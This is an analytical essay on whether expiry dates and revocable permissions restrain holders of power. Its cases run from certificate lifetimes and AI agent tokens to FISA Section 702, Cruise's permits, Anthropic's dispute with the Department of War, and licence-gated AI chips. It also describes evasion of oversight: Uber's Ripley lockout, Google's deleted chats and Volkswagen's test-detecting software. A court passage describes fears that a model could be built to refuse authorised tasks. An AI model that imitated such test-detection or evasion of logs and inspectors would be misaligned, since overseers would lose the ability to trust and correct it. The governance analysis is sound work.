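Firefox has since become much better at checking for revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system that sends the browser a compressed record of revocations, so the browser can check certificates locally. According to Mozilla, the record covers every revocation and needs about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. daily.dev's *CRLite*, a summary of Mozilla's announcement, says Chrome covers 1 per cent of revocations. Mozilla has also prepared a release for Android, where Liu and colleagues had found that none of the browsers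 they could test checked for revocation.

Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* gave April 2025 as the expected date for the system's arrival in desktop Firefox. A user later reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox was still accepting revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt had stopped answering status queries about new certificates before Firefox's new check was fully working.

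### From 398 days to 47

Expiry needs much less cooperation than revocation. The end date is in the certificate, so the browser only has to compare it with a clock. This is a large part of the case for shorter lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, calls reliance on revocation alone "untenable" and validity periods "incredibly reliable". Its rules have always required authorities to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but it admits that they don't consistently do so.

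Apple proposed the change. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it. The four browser makers that voted, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, all supported it. The first reduction is already in force.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
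| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column assumes that the theft is equally likely at any moment in the certificate's life, so that on average half the lifetime remains. Revocation shortens this if it works. Let r be the share of cases in which it takes effect after five days, and L the certificate's lifetime in days. If revocation never takes effect in the other cases, the thief can use the key for an average of about

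5r + (1 − r) × L/2

days. With a lifetime of 398 days and r at 90 per cent, that is 4.5 + 19.9 = 24.4 days. A 47-day certificate with no revocation at all gives 23.5, so the short lifetime alone does about as well as a long one with revocation that works nine times out of ten. For the long certificate to do better, r would have to exceed roughly 90.5 per cent.

The figures of 90 per cent and five days are invented for illustration, and the response to Heartbleed suggests they are optimistic. If only 13 per cent of owners revoked their certificates, the average exposure with a 398-day certificate would be 174 days, even if those owners all revoked within five days and every browser detected the revocation.

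The average also doesn't show the worst case. With the long certificate, revocation fails after one theft in ten, and the thief may then have more than a year to use it, compared with at most 47 days for the short one. Combining the two methods works best, since 47-day certificates with the same 90 per cent revocation rate would reduce the thief's average time to just under seven days.

None of this helps if the thief still has access to the server and can steal the next key, or if the site renews its certificate but keeps the old key. Even 47 days is a long time to impersonate someone. DigiNotar's intruder did his damage with the false certificate for google.com within weeks.

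Let's Encrypt is therefore shortening its certificates' lifetimes further. They last 90 days by default, and heise's *Web PKI* reports that this will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 a year later. Since January 2026, any customer has also been able to request a certificate that lasts 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). On the same assumptions, a thief would be able to use the key to such a certificate for an average of 80 hours, or a little over three days, even if nobody revoked the certificate.

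Even an hour may be too long for an AI agent's token to last, because an agent that makes one request a second can make 3,600 before the token expires. The token should therefore also limit the number of actions or the total amount of money, as Ana's does.

### The costs of short and narrow permissions

A permission can expire while it is still needed. A company that renews 1,000 certificates at the last moment would make about 920 renewals a year with 398-day certificates and about 7,770 with 47-day ones. If one renewal in a thousand failed unnoticed, the company would go from about one outage a year to nearly eight. Encryption Consulting, which sells services in this field, argues that manual renewal can't keep up with the new schedule. heise expects most administrators who use Let's Encrypt to notice little, because their software already renews certificates automatically. But automation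 can't help if the certificate authority is down for a week and a site's certificate lasts only 160 hours. An agent's token could likewise expire after the agent has paid for the chairs but before it has arranged delivery.

Automatic renewal is reasonable for certificates because it checks a fact, whether the applicant controls the domain. Deciding whether an agent should still have access to the payroll requires judgement. If a script renews that access every night, the expiry date still limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but nobody reconsiders the permission.

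Asking a person to approve every action can lead to what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without reading them. NIST compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. Two-person approval is vulnerable too, because a second approver with 200 requests to review in a morning won't study each one. South and colleagues would let fixed rules handle routine requests and ask a person only about unusual or sensitive ones. NIST mentions another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the whole task in advance. Both reduce the number of questions, but someone still has to decide which actions are routine, and a mistake there lets a dangerous action through without anyone seeing it.

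Narrow permissions interrupt work, so people are tempted to grant broad ones. NIST describes users who give an agent their passwords, or run it on a laptop under their own account, where it can do whatever they can. A token limited to €3,000 does little to restrict an agent that also has Ana's password. Even an agent with tight permissions may find credentials that somebody forgot to delete, so a company has to remove old credentials as well as limit new ones.

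Limited tokens give power to whoever issues them. An issuer can refuse a token to someone who should have one, or make one for itself. DigiNotar's false certificates showed how much damage that power can do when an attacker gains it. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft for US agencies and their cloud providers, gives advice on preventing forgery and theft, but that advice can't remove the issuer's own ability to create tokens.

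Short lifetimes give the issuing authority more power, because a website with 47-day certificates must renew them about eight times a year and the authority can refuse each time. A central identity provider may also learn a great deal about what people's agents are doing, because services use it to verify the agents' tokens. South and colleagues discuss credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs and that the service can check without always relying on one provider, but supporting revocation of these credentials on a large scale would take more work.

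An issuer can always make another token, so an expiry date doesn't restrain it. A public log of every token, like the logs kept for certificates, would let outsiders spot tokens that the issuer should not have issued. Requiring a second, independent organisation to sign each token would stop the issuer from acting alone, but it would also let either organisation block a legitimate token.

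## Do expiry dates and revocable permissions restrain institutions?

An expired certificate stops working even if the website's owner wants to keep using it. But an institution with a temporary legal power can lobby for an extension, and some institutions can extend their own powers. A sunset clause ends a law or legal power on a set date unless somebody renews it, so how well it restrains an institution depends on who can renew the law or power and what happens if they don't.

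Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has had a sunset clause since Congress passed it in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be outside the country. The agencies collect from hundreds of thousands of people a year this way, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court certifies the programme as a whole once a year instead of issuing a warrant for each person.

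Messages that Americans send to a target go into the same database, and the agencies can search it for an American's name or email address. Most of the argument about Section 702 is about these searches.

### What the renewals changed

The Justice Department audits the FBI's searches and reports violations to the court. A 2022 court opinion, which the government published a year later, revealed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A coalition letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* also lists members of Congress and journalists among those searched.

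Congress renewed the law four times before 2026, not counting a stopgap of a few weeks. Two of those renewals changed little except the expiry date.

| Renewed | Until | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | December 2017 | None |
| January 2018 | December 2023 | Court-approved rules for searches; a court order before the FBI reads the results in some criminal cases |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | None |
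| April 2024 | April 2026 | Stricter approval of FBI searches; a ban on most searches made only to find evidence of a crime; more companies obliged to cooperate |

A deadline can also help those who want more power. The 2024 renewal restricted the FBI but also widened the range of companies that must hand over data. An amendment requiring a warrant to search the data for Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

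The steepest recorded fall in FBI searches of Section 702 data for Americans came between renewals of the law. Until mid-2021 the FBI's software included Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. The FBI then reversed the setting, so staff had to opt in. According to the intelligence director's annual reports, searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year. More than half of the earlier searches came from a single investigation into foreign hackers, but without those the number still fell by roughly nine-tenths. The FBI tightened its approval rules in the same period, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the new setting. The law's December 2023 expiry date may also have contributed, because the FBI needed to show Congress some improvement.

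### The 2026 lapse

By April 2026 Congress could not agree on a renewal. Donald Trump wanted 18 months without changes, and House Speaker Mike Johnson later proposed three years, but conservative Republicans held out for a warrant requirement (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). Some Democrats who had previously supported the programme did not trust the Trump administration with it. After a five-year renewal failed, Congress extended the deadline from 20 to 30 April (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026).

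On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill to renew Section 702 for three years. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists the bill's safeguards, which include monthly outside reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. FBI attorneys, rather than supervisors, would approve these searches. The bill also included an unrelated ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency. On 5 June a Senate vote to take up the bill failed, 47 to 52.

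Negotiations had stalled over Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as temporary head of the intelligence director's office. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed a deadline to renew it, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

Collection continued after the lapse because the court had issued its yearly certification in March, and the law allows collection until that certification expires on 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data. Before the deadline, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley had warned that lawsuits might interrupt the programme, and some carriers had suggested they might stop cooperating. But Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, told a hearing that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection.

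The fallback gives the agencies about nine months of surveillance under a law that has expired. There is a good argument for this, since a dispute over a digital currency shouldn't suddenly cut off a government's intelligence. But it also means that missing the deadline has had almost no effect on the agencies, so they have had little reason to offer concessions in return for a quick renewal. They may come under pressure in March. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged officials to get a renewal before the new Congress sits, because he expects that Congress to pass "a very different 702".

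The administration wants Congress to restore Section 702, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups object that using the defence bill would prevent a separate vote on a warrant requirement. As of 18 November, it was still undecided whether the bill would include the restoration, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

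Congress is also deciding without important evidence. FBI director Kash Patel says his agency's searches are more than 99 per cent compliant. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that analysts had used filters to narrow broad results to particular people, including Americans, and the agencies did not log this as searching. The audits and the yearly count missed these searches, and a compliance rate calculated from the log would miss them too.

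The surveillance court objected to the filters but still approved another year of collection. According to its documentation, the administration reviews such rulings for release within 180 days, a period that ended on 13 September. A *WIRED* report in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* says the ruling remained secret and two senators had demanded an explanation by 6 November.

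### Emergencies that renew themselves

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American president can declare an emergency and gain special powers, such as freezing foreigners' assets. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. More than 40 were in force at the start of 2025, and Trump has declared others since. The oldest concerns Iran. Jimmy Carter declared it in November 1979, ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and every president since has continued it.

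A yearly expiry does little here because the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. The Act tells Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for decades. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of vote in 1983, so Congress changed the Act to require a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the president and 34 senators can keep an emergency going. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

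Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before the administration had planned to. President Biden opposed the resolution but signed it. This is weak evidence of restraint, since the president had already decided to give up the power.

American states have tried sunset laws more widely. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that closed agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and about 35 states copied the idea within a few years. By the early 1990s, around a third of them had repealed or suspended their laws, largely because reviews took a lot of time and abolished few important agencies. Texas, where a permanent commission with paid staff examines each agency, kept its law and has abolished dozens of agencies. The states chose their own systems, so we can't be sure from this comparison that the staff made the difference, but a deadline alone doesn't give anyone time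 to do the reviews.

Surveillance powers sometimes expire for good. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in March 2020 and Congress did not revive it, though investigations already under way could continue. The agency had already abandoned its phone-records programme, so it had less reason to fight for Section 215 than it has for Section 702, which supplies material for more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefings.

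### Cruise loses its permits

A revocable permit can work faster than an expiry date, because the authority that issued it doesn't have to wait. On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

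The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permits. According to the DMV, the company showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Officials learned of the dragging from another agency, asked for the rest of the video, and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired concluded that staff had intended to, but that internet problems had probably interrupted the video and nobody had described the dragging aloud.

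On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect. This was 22 days after the accident and 11 after the DMV received the full video. The DMV didn't need a vote or court order. The state's utilities commission, which regulated the taxi service, suspended its own permit the same day. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver at the wheel, but it soon stopped its driverless cars in other states too.

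The company's chief executive resigned in November. The driverless service never reopened, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Three authorities fined Cruise a total of about $2.1 million for what it had told them or left out. Losing the permits clearly did Cruise far more harm than the fines. A revocable permit makes the sanction in the deterrence condition as large as the business that depends on the permit.

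Still, the DMV had to find out about the dragging before it could act. If the other agency had said nothing, the taxis might have stayed on the road for weeks longer. Cruise was also fairly easy to suspend, because a pedestrian had been badly injured, there was a recording, and competitors were ready to offer the same service. A regulator would find it harder to suspend a system that hospitals or the army depended on. The European Commission, which can have an AI model withdrawn from the market, may face that difficulty.

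### Anthropic's terms and the Department of War

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, used Anthropic's model Claude under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no means of enforcing these terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The department's version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read those either.

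In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, and that existing laws were not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

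Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, answered that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. His objection has some force, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Officials also said that Anthropic had proposed that they call the company in real time if they needed an exception, and an army can hardly wait for a software company's permission. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date or the government interprets it in secret, as the hidden ruling on Section 702 shows.

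On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as indispensable.

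After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with the company. The department gave itself up to six months to phase Claude out. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban that still let contractors use Claude for other customers.

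OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. By OpenAI's account, the agreement allowed all lawful purposes and based its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely on existing law and policy. OpenAI said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders can't easily judge whether he was right. But on paper, OpenAI accepted looser limits than Anthropic and kept better means of noticing a breach.

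Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The department could choose another supplier, but it could not punish Anthropic across the whole economy. The judge also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Days after the ultimatum expired, a senior official was still telling Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a contract.

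The appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided differently on 25 September under another law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers manipulation by "any person". Two of the three judges held that good intentions were irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The third judge dissented.

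The ruling leaves suppliers with a difficult choice between limits that exist only in a contract, which the customer can break undetected, and limits trained into the model, which may now count as a reason to exclude the supplier. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's side, arguing that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter an essential technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Anthropic replies that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

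For now the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, while the California injunction still blocks the wider ban. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

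### Chips with a licence to renew

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed giving advanced AI chips security features that let a regulator or manufacturer control how people use the chips. One version is a chip that stops, or slows down sharply, unless it receives a fresh licence.

The licence is a short message that names one chip, allows it a certain amount of computing, and carries the licensor's digital signature. The chip checks the signature with a stored public key and rejects any licence it has used before. After accepting a licence, it counts its operations and stops when the allowance runs out. Counting operations avoids the need for a clock that the owner cannot set back.

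Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and each licence covers 30 days of constant use, or about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Illinois audit law begins to apply, would keep 10,000 such chips busy for 116 days. Each chip would need three renewals after its first licence, so the licensor would have three chances to stop the run.

Much of the technology for making AI chips depend on renewable licences already exists. The chips check that their internal software carries the manufacturer's signature, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But these protections were designed for owners with little reason to attack their own chips. A government denied renewals could afford to take chips apart in a laboratory, and a single software flaw might let owners bypass the licence check on thousands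 of chips at once. Most of the millions of chips already sold would not be covered. Congress has focused more on locating chips than on disabling them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, but would not make them need a licence to operate.

The strongest objection is that the licensor, like the issuer of an agent's token, could refuse a renewal, and could use that power to shut down a rival company, a hospital or another country's research. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches, partly because hackers would look for them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because foreign customers would be reluctant to buy such chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The Anthropic case suggests how a government might use the power.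 Hegseth issued a sweeping ban during a contract dispute, and the courts took six months to reach their first final judgment on it.

Requiring several independent bodies to sign a refusal would make such abuse harder. But the chip's permission would then renew by default, making the scheme somewhat less effective against a dangerous training run. If all of them had to sign each renewal instead, any one of them could block it, as with agents' tokens.

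### Who has to act

Section 702 and the emergency over Iran both have expiry dates, yet both have continued. Cruise stopped operating, although the DMV's power over it had no expiry date. The table compares what happens in each case if the people in charge do nothing.

| Limit | Who must act to keep the power alive | If nobody acts | Operation during a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Congress and the president | The law lapses | Continues until the yearly certification ends |
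| National emergency | The president alone | It ends after a year | Continues, unless Congress can override a veto |
| Cruise's permits, once suspended | The DMV | The suspension stays | Stopped, except with a safety driver |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Nobody; Anthropic had to detect and contest a breach | Use continues | Continued, out of Anthropic's sight |
| Proposed chip licence | The licensor | The chip stops | Stops when the allowance runs out |

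Cruise had to persuade someone else before it could start again, and every week of delay cost it money. A president can continue an emergency without persuading anyone. Section 702 falls between these cases, because the agencies need Congress to renew it but can keep using it for most of a year while they wait. These few cases can't establish a general rule, and Cruise was also much weaker than a president or an intelligence agency. But they suggest that how long a power is granted for matters less than whether its holder can keep using it while others argue about it.

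If the whole power ends at the deadline, lawmakers who fear the consequences may rush to renew a bad law. A lapse could instead remove only the disputed part of the power. Under Section 702, the agencies might keep collecting foreigners' messages until the certification ends but lose the right to search them for information about Americans on the day the law expires. The agencies would then have a reason to bargain before June, and Congress could refuse them without ending the whole programme.

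## How do companies and agencies resist logs, inspections and limits?

Filtered searches of Section 702 data went unlogged, but nobody has shown that the analysts who ran them meant to avoid the auditors. Other organisations have deliberately hidden evidence, which makes an inspection less likely to find the abuse and usually costs less than fighting an inspector in court.

### Bankers' private phones

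American brokers must keep business messages for years so that regulators can read them. By the late 2010s, many bankers were doing business over WhatsApp and text messages on personal phones, which their employers did not record. In December 2021, JPMorgan's securities arm admitted that the supervisors responsible for preventing this were doing it themselves. When the firm received subpoenas in several investigations, it often didn't search those phones, and some of the evidence was permanently lost. It paid $200 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the parent bank's revenue that year.

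The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, then penalized firms across much of the industry. In September 2022 the SEC announced settlements of $1.1 billion with 15 large brokers and an affiliated investment adviser, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). Compliance Week puts the two regulators' combined penalties since December 2021 at nearly $3.6 billion. Firms also had to admit their failures and hire independent consultants to review how they kept messages.

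The regulators could impose these penalties without knowing what the missing messages said, because the offence was failing to keep them. Otherwise, the firms that had lost the most evidence would have been the hardest to punish.

Regulators also reduced fines for firms that reported themselves. Alston & Bird describe fines of as little as 10 per cent of what comparable firms paid. If a firm would pay 100 if caught and 10 if it reported itself, it can expect to pay less by reporting when it thinks the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent.

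That chance depends on the regulator continuing to pursue these cases. Twelve more firms agreed to pay $63.1 million in January 2025, a week before the change of administration. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that the SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, nearly 22 per cent fewer than the year before, and that it had deliberately refocused on fraud. Fraud does more harm than failing to keep text messages, but investigators often need those messages to prove fraud.

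### Google's chats

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of app sales on Android phones. A company in a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and Google automatically kept the emails of the employees concerned. But it deleted their one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless somebody switched on the history setting. Google left each employee to decide which chats mattered and didn't check what they did.

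Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google had meant to keep the chats out of the litigation. In a July 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) recalled worse evidence from the trial, including testimony that employees, among them the chief executive, had improperly claimed lawyer-client privilege to keep communications secret. Staff widely understood that they should discuss sensitive topics where no record would be kept.

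Federal rules let a judge end a case in the other side's favour if a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. Donato chose a milder remedy, an adverse inference, which lets a court assume that missing records were damaging to whoever destroyed them. The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell* (2023) reports that he told jurors they "may infer" the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google. Legal Dive repeats a press report that he told them to assume this, which would have been a stronger instruction.

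The jury took less than four hours to find for Epic on every count. But the jurors had heard a month of other evidence and gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats mattered.

Other judges have been more reluctant to draw an adverse inference. In the US government's two antitrust cases against Google, over search and advertising technology, both judges criticised the company's handling of chats but ruled against it on other evidence, without drawing the inference. Edelman reports in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* that plaintiffs in another group of cases, in New York, asked in May 2025 for permission to seek one.

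Jurors may be allowed to infer that deleted messages were damaging, but they are free to reject that inference, so it is a weak deterrent for the worst offenders. If the real messages are more damaging than anything a jury would imagine, the company still gains by deleting them. The remedy also requires a court case, a duty to preserve the records and, for this kind of inference, proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

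Records are more reliable when employees can't choose whether to keep them. In February 2023 Google agreed to keep chat history switched on for staff who had a duty to preserve evidence. Until then, those employees could decide whether to leave it on, much as some police officers can decide when their body cameras record.

### The Post Office and Horizon

An altered record can be harder to detect than a deleted chat, which leaves a gap that the other side may notice. In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Its records looked complete, but people outside the branches could alter them. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches as their own businesses, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed.

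Horizon had faults that created shortfalls when no money was missing. Fujitsu's support staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and some of these would look as if the sub-postmaster had entered them. For years the Post Office denied that staff could insert transactions remotely.

English law made the denial hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament abolished that requirement, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu held the detailed records that contained the best evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more data before her trial and was jailed in 2010 while pregnant.

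Around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The BBC puts the number wrongly accused at more than 900. The Post Office relied on Horizon and also brought most of the cases itself.

The Post Office's account was discredited only after outsiders obtained evidence. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described the remote access on BBC television in 2015. A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that the original Horizon system was unreliable and that Fujitsu could insert transactions without a sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

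The public inquiry could not compel witnesses to testify or hand over documents until June 2021, when it became statutory (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report, on the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) quotes his description of their ordeal as "disastrous". At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

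Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims* reports that Williams was also satisfied that Post Office employees, senior and junior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The remaining volumes were not due before September 2026, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* says the police are waiting for them before recommending any charges. Compensation has moved faster than punishment, and in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair says that 9,100 people have received more than £1.2 billion.

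If an independent body had received a copy of every entry as the branch made it, sub-postmasters could have compared that copy with Fujitsu's version and exposed the problem much earlier. The copy would also have needed proof of who made each entry, since it would otherwise have recorded Fujitsu's insertions as if the branch had made them. Each branch could have signed its entries with a cryptographic key that Fujitsu didn't have, so any transaction Fujitsu inserted would have lacked a valid signature. These measures would not have fixed the software faults, but they would have made it much harder to tell a court that only the sub-postmaster could have changed the accounts.

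The Post Office case can't show how well outside custody of logs works, because nobody tried it there. Certificate Transparency is better evidence, because outsiders used its public logs to find the unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address. The Post Office inquiry's power to compel evidence worked, but it came more than twenty years after the first prosecutions.

### Uber locks its computers

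In May 2015 about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority arrived at Uber's Montreal office with a warrant. Managers had been trained for this and paged a special number so that staff at Uber's San Francisco headquarters could remotely lock the office's computers with a tool called Ripley. 9to5Google's *Uber had secret program called ‘Ripley’ that would nuke entire office’s electronics* (2018) summarises Bloomberg's report that Uber used the tool more than 20 times between spring 2015 and late 2016, including in Brussels and Hong Kong.

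The Washington Post later studied the Uber Files, a large leak of company documents, and counted more than a dozen occasions in at least six countries when Uber had discussed or used the tool. The Post couldn't determine whether the authorities eventually got everything they wanted. In at least one case, Uber handed over records after investigators returned with a second warrant. During a raid in Paris, executives pretended to be confused while they discussed cutting the office's connection to Uber's systems, according to ITPro's *Uber 'kill switch' blocked authorities from IT systems*.

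Uber confirmed in January 2018 that the tool had existed and said it was no longer in use, according to *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018). After the leak, the company said its software should never have been used to thwart legitimate regulators. A spokesperson for former chief executive Travis Kalanick denied that he had used the tool to obstruct justice and pointed out that nobody had ever charged him with it.

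The denial is hard to disprove from the technology alone, because a company has good reasons to be able to lock a stolen laptop. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent to obstruct an investigation. The leaked emails, in which Kalanick and other executives told technical staff to cut access, are much better evidence of intent than the tool is, but they did not become public until seven years after the Montreal raid.

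European competition law avoids much of this difficulty. In 2006 inspectors sealed a room overnight at the German energy company E.ON and found the seal broken in the morning. The company suggested innocent explanations, including a cleaning product. The European Commission fined E.ON €38 million without having to show that anyone had entered the room or removed a document, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2012. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection.

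Penalties can fall on individuals too. In 2022, a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal inquiry by concealing a data breach that affected 57 million people. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The case had nothing to do with Ripley, but it gives other executives a personal reason to cooperate, which a fine on their employer may not.

A company that controls access by contract can legally withhold records without a tool like Ripley. AI developers, for example, can do this through the terms they set for outside evaluators. Obstruction penalties therefore help only if the inspector has a legal right to the records.

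### Volkswagen's test mode

Official emissions tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test from signs such as speed, running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. For years, regulators with full authority to test the cars accurately measured emissions levels that occurred only in the test.

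Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without access to the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned them to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving. They drove three cars around California with portable instruments in the back. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

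The road tests showed that the cars polluted too much, but not why. After the results appeared in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. As with Cruise, regulators could keep the company's product off the road during the dispute.

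Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges including obstruction of justice, and paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. American courts sent two of its employees to prison, one for seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. The European Union added road tests to its approval process in 2017.

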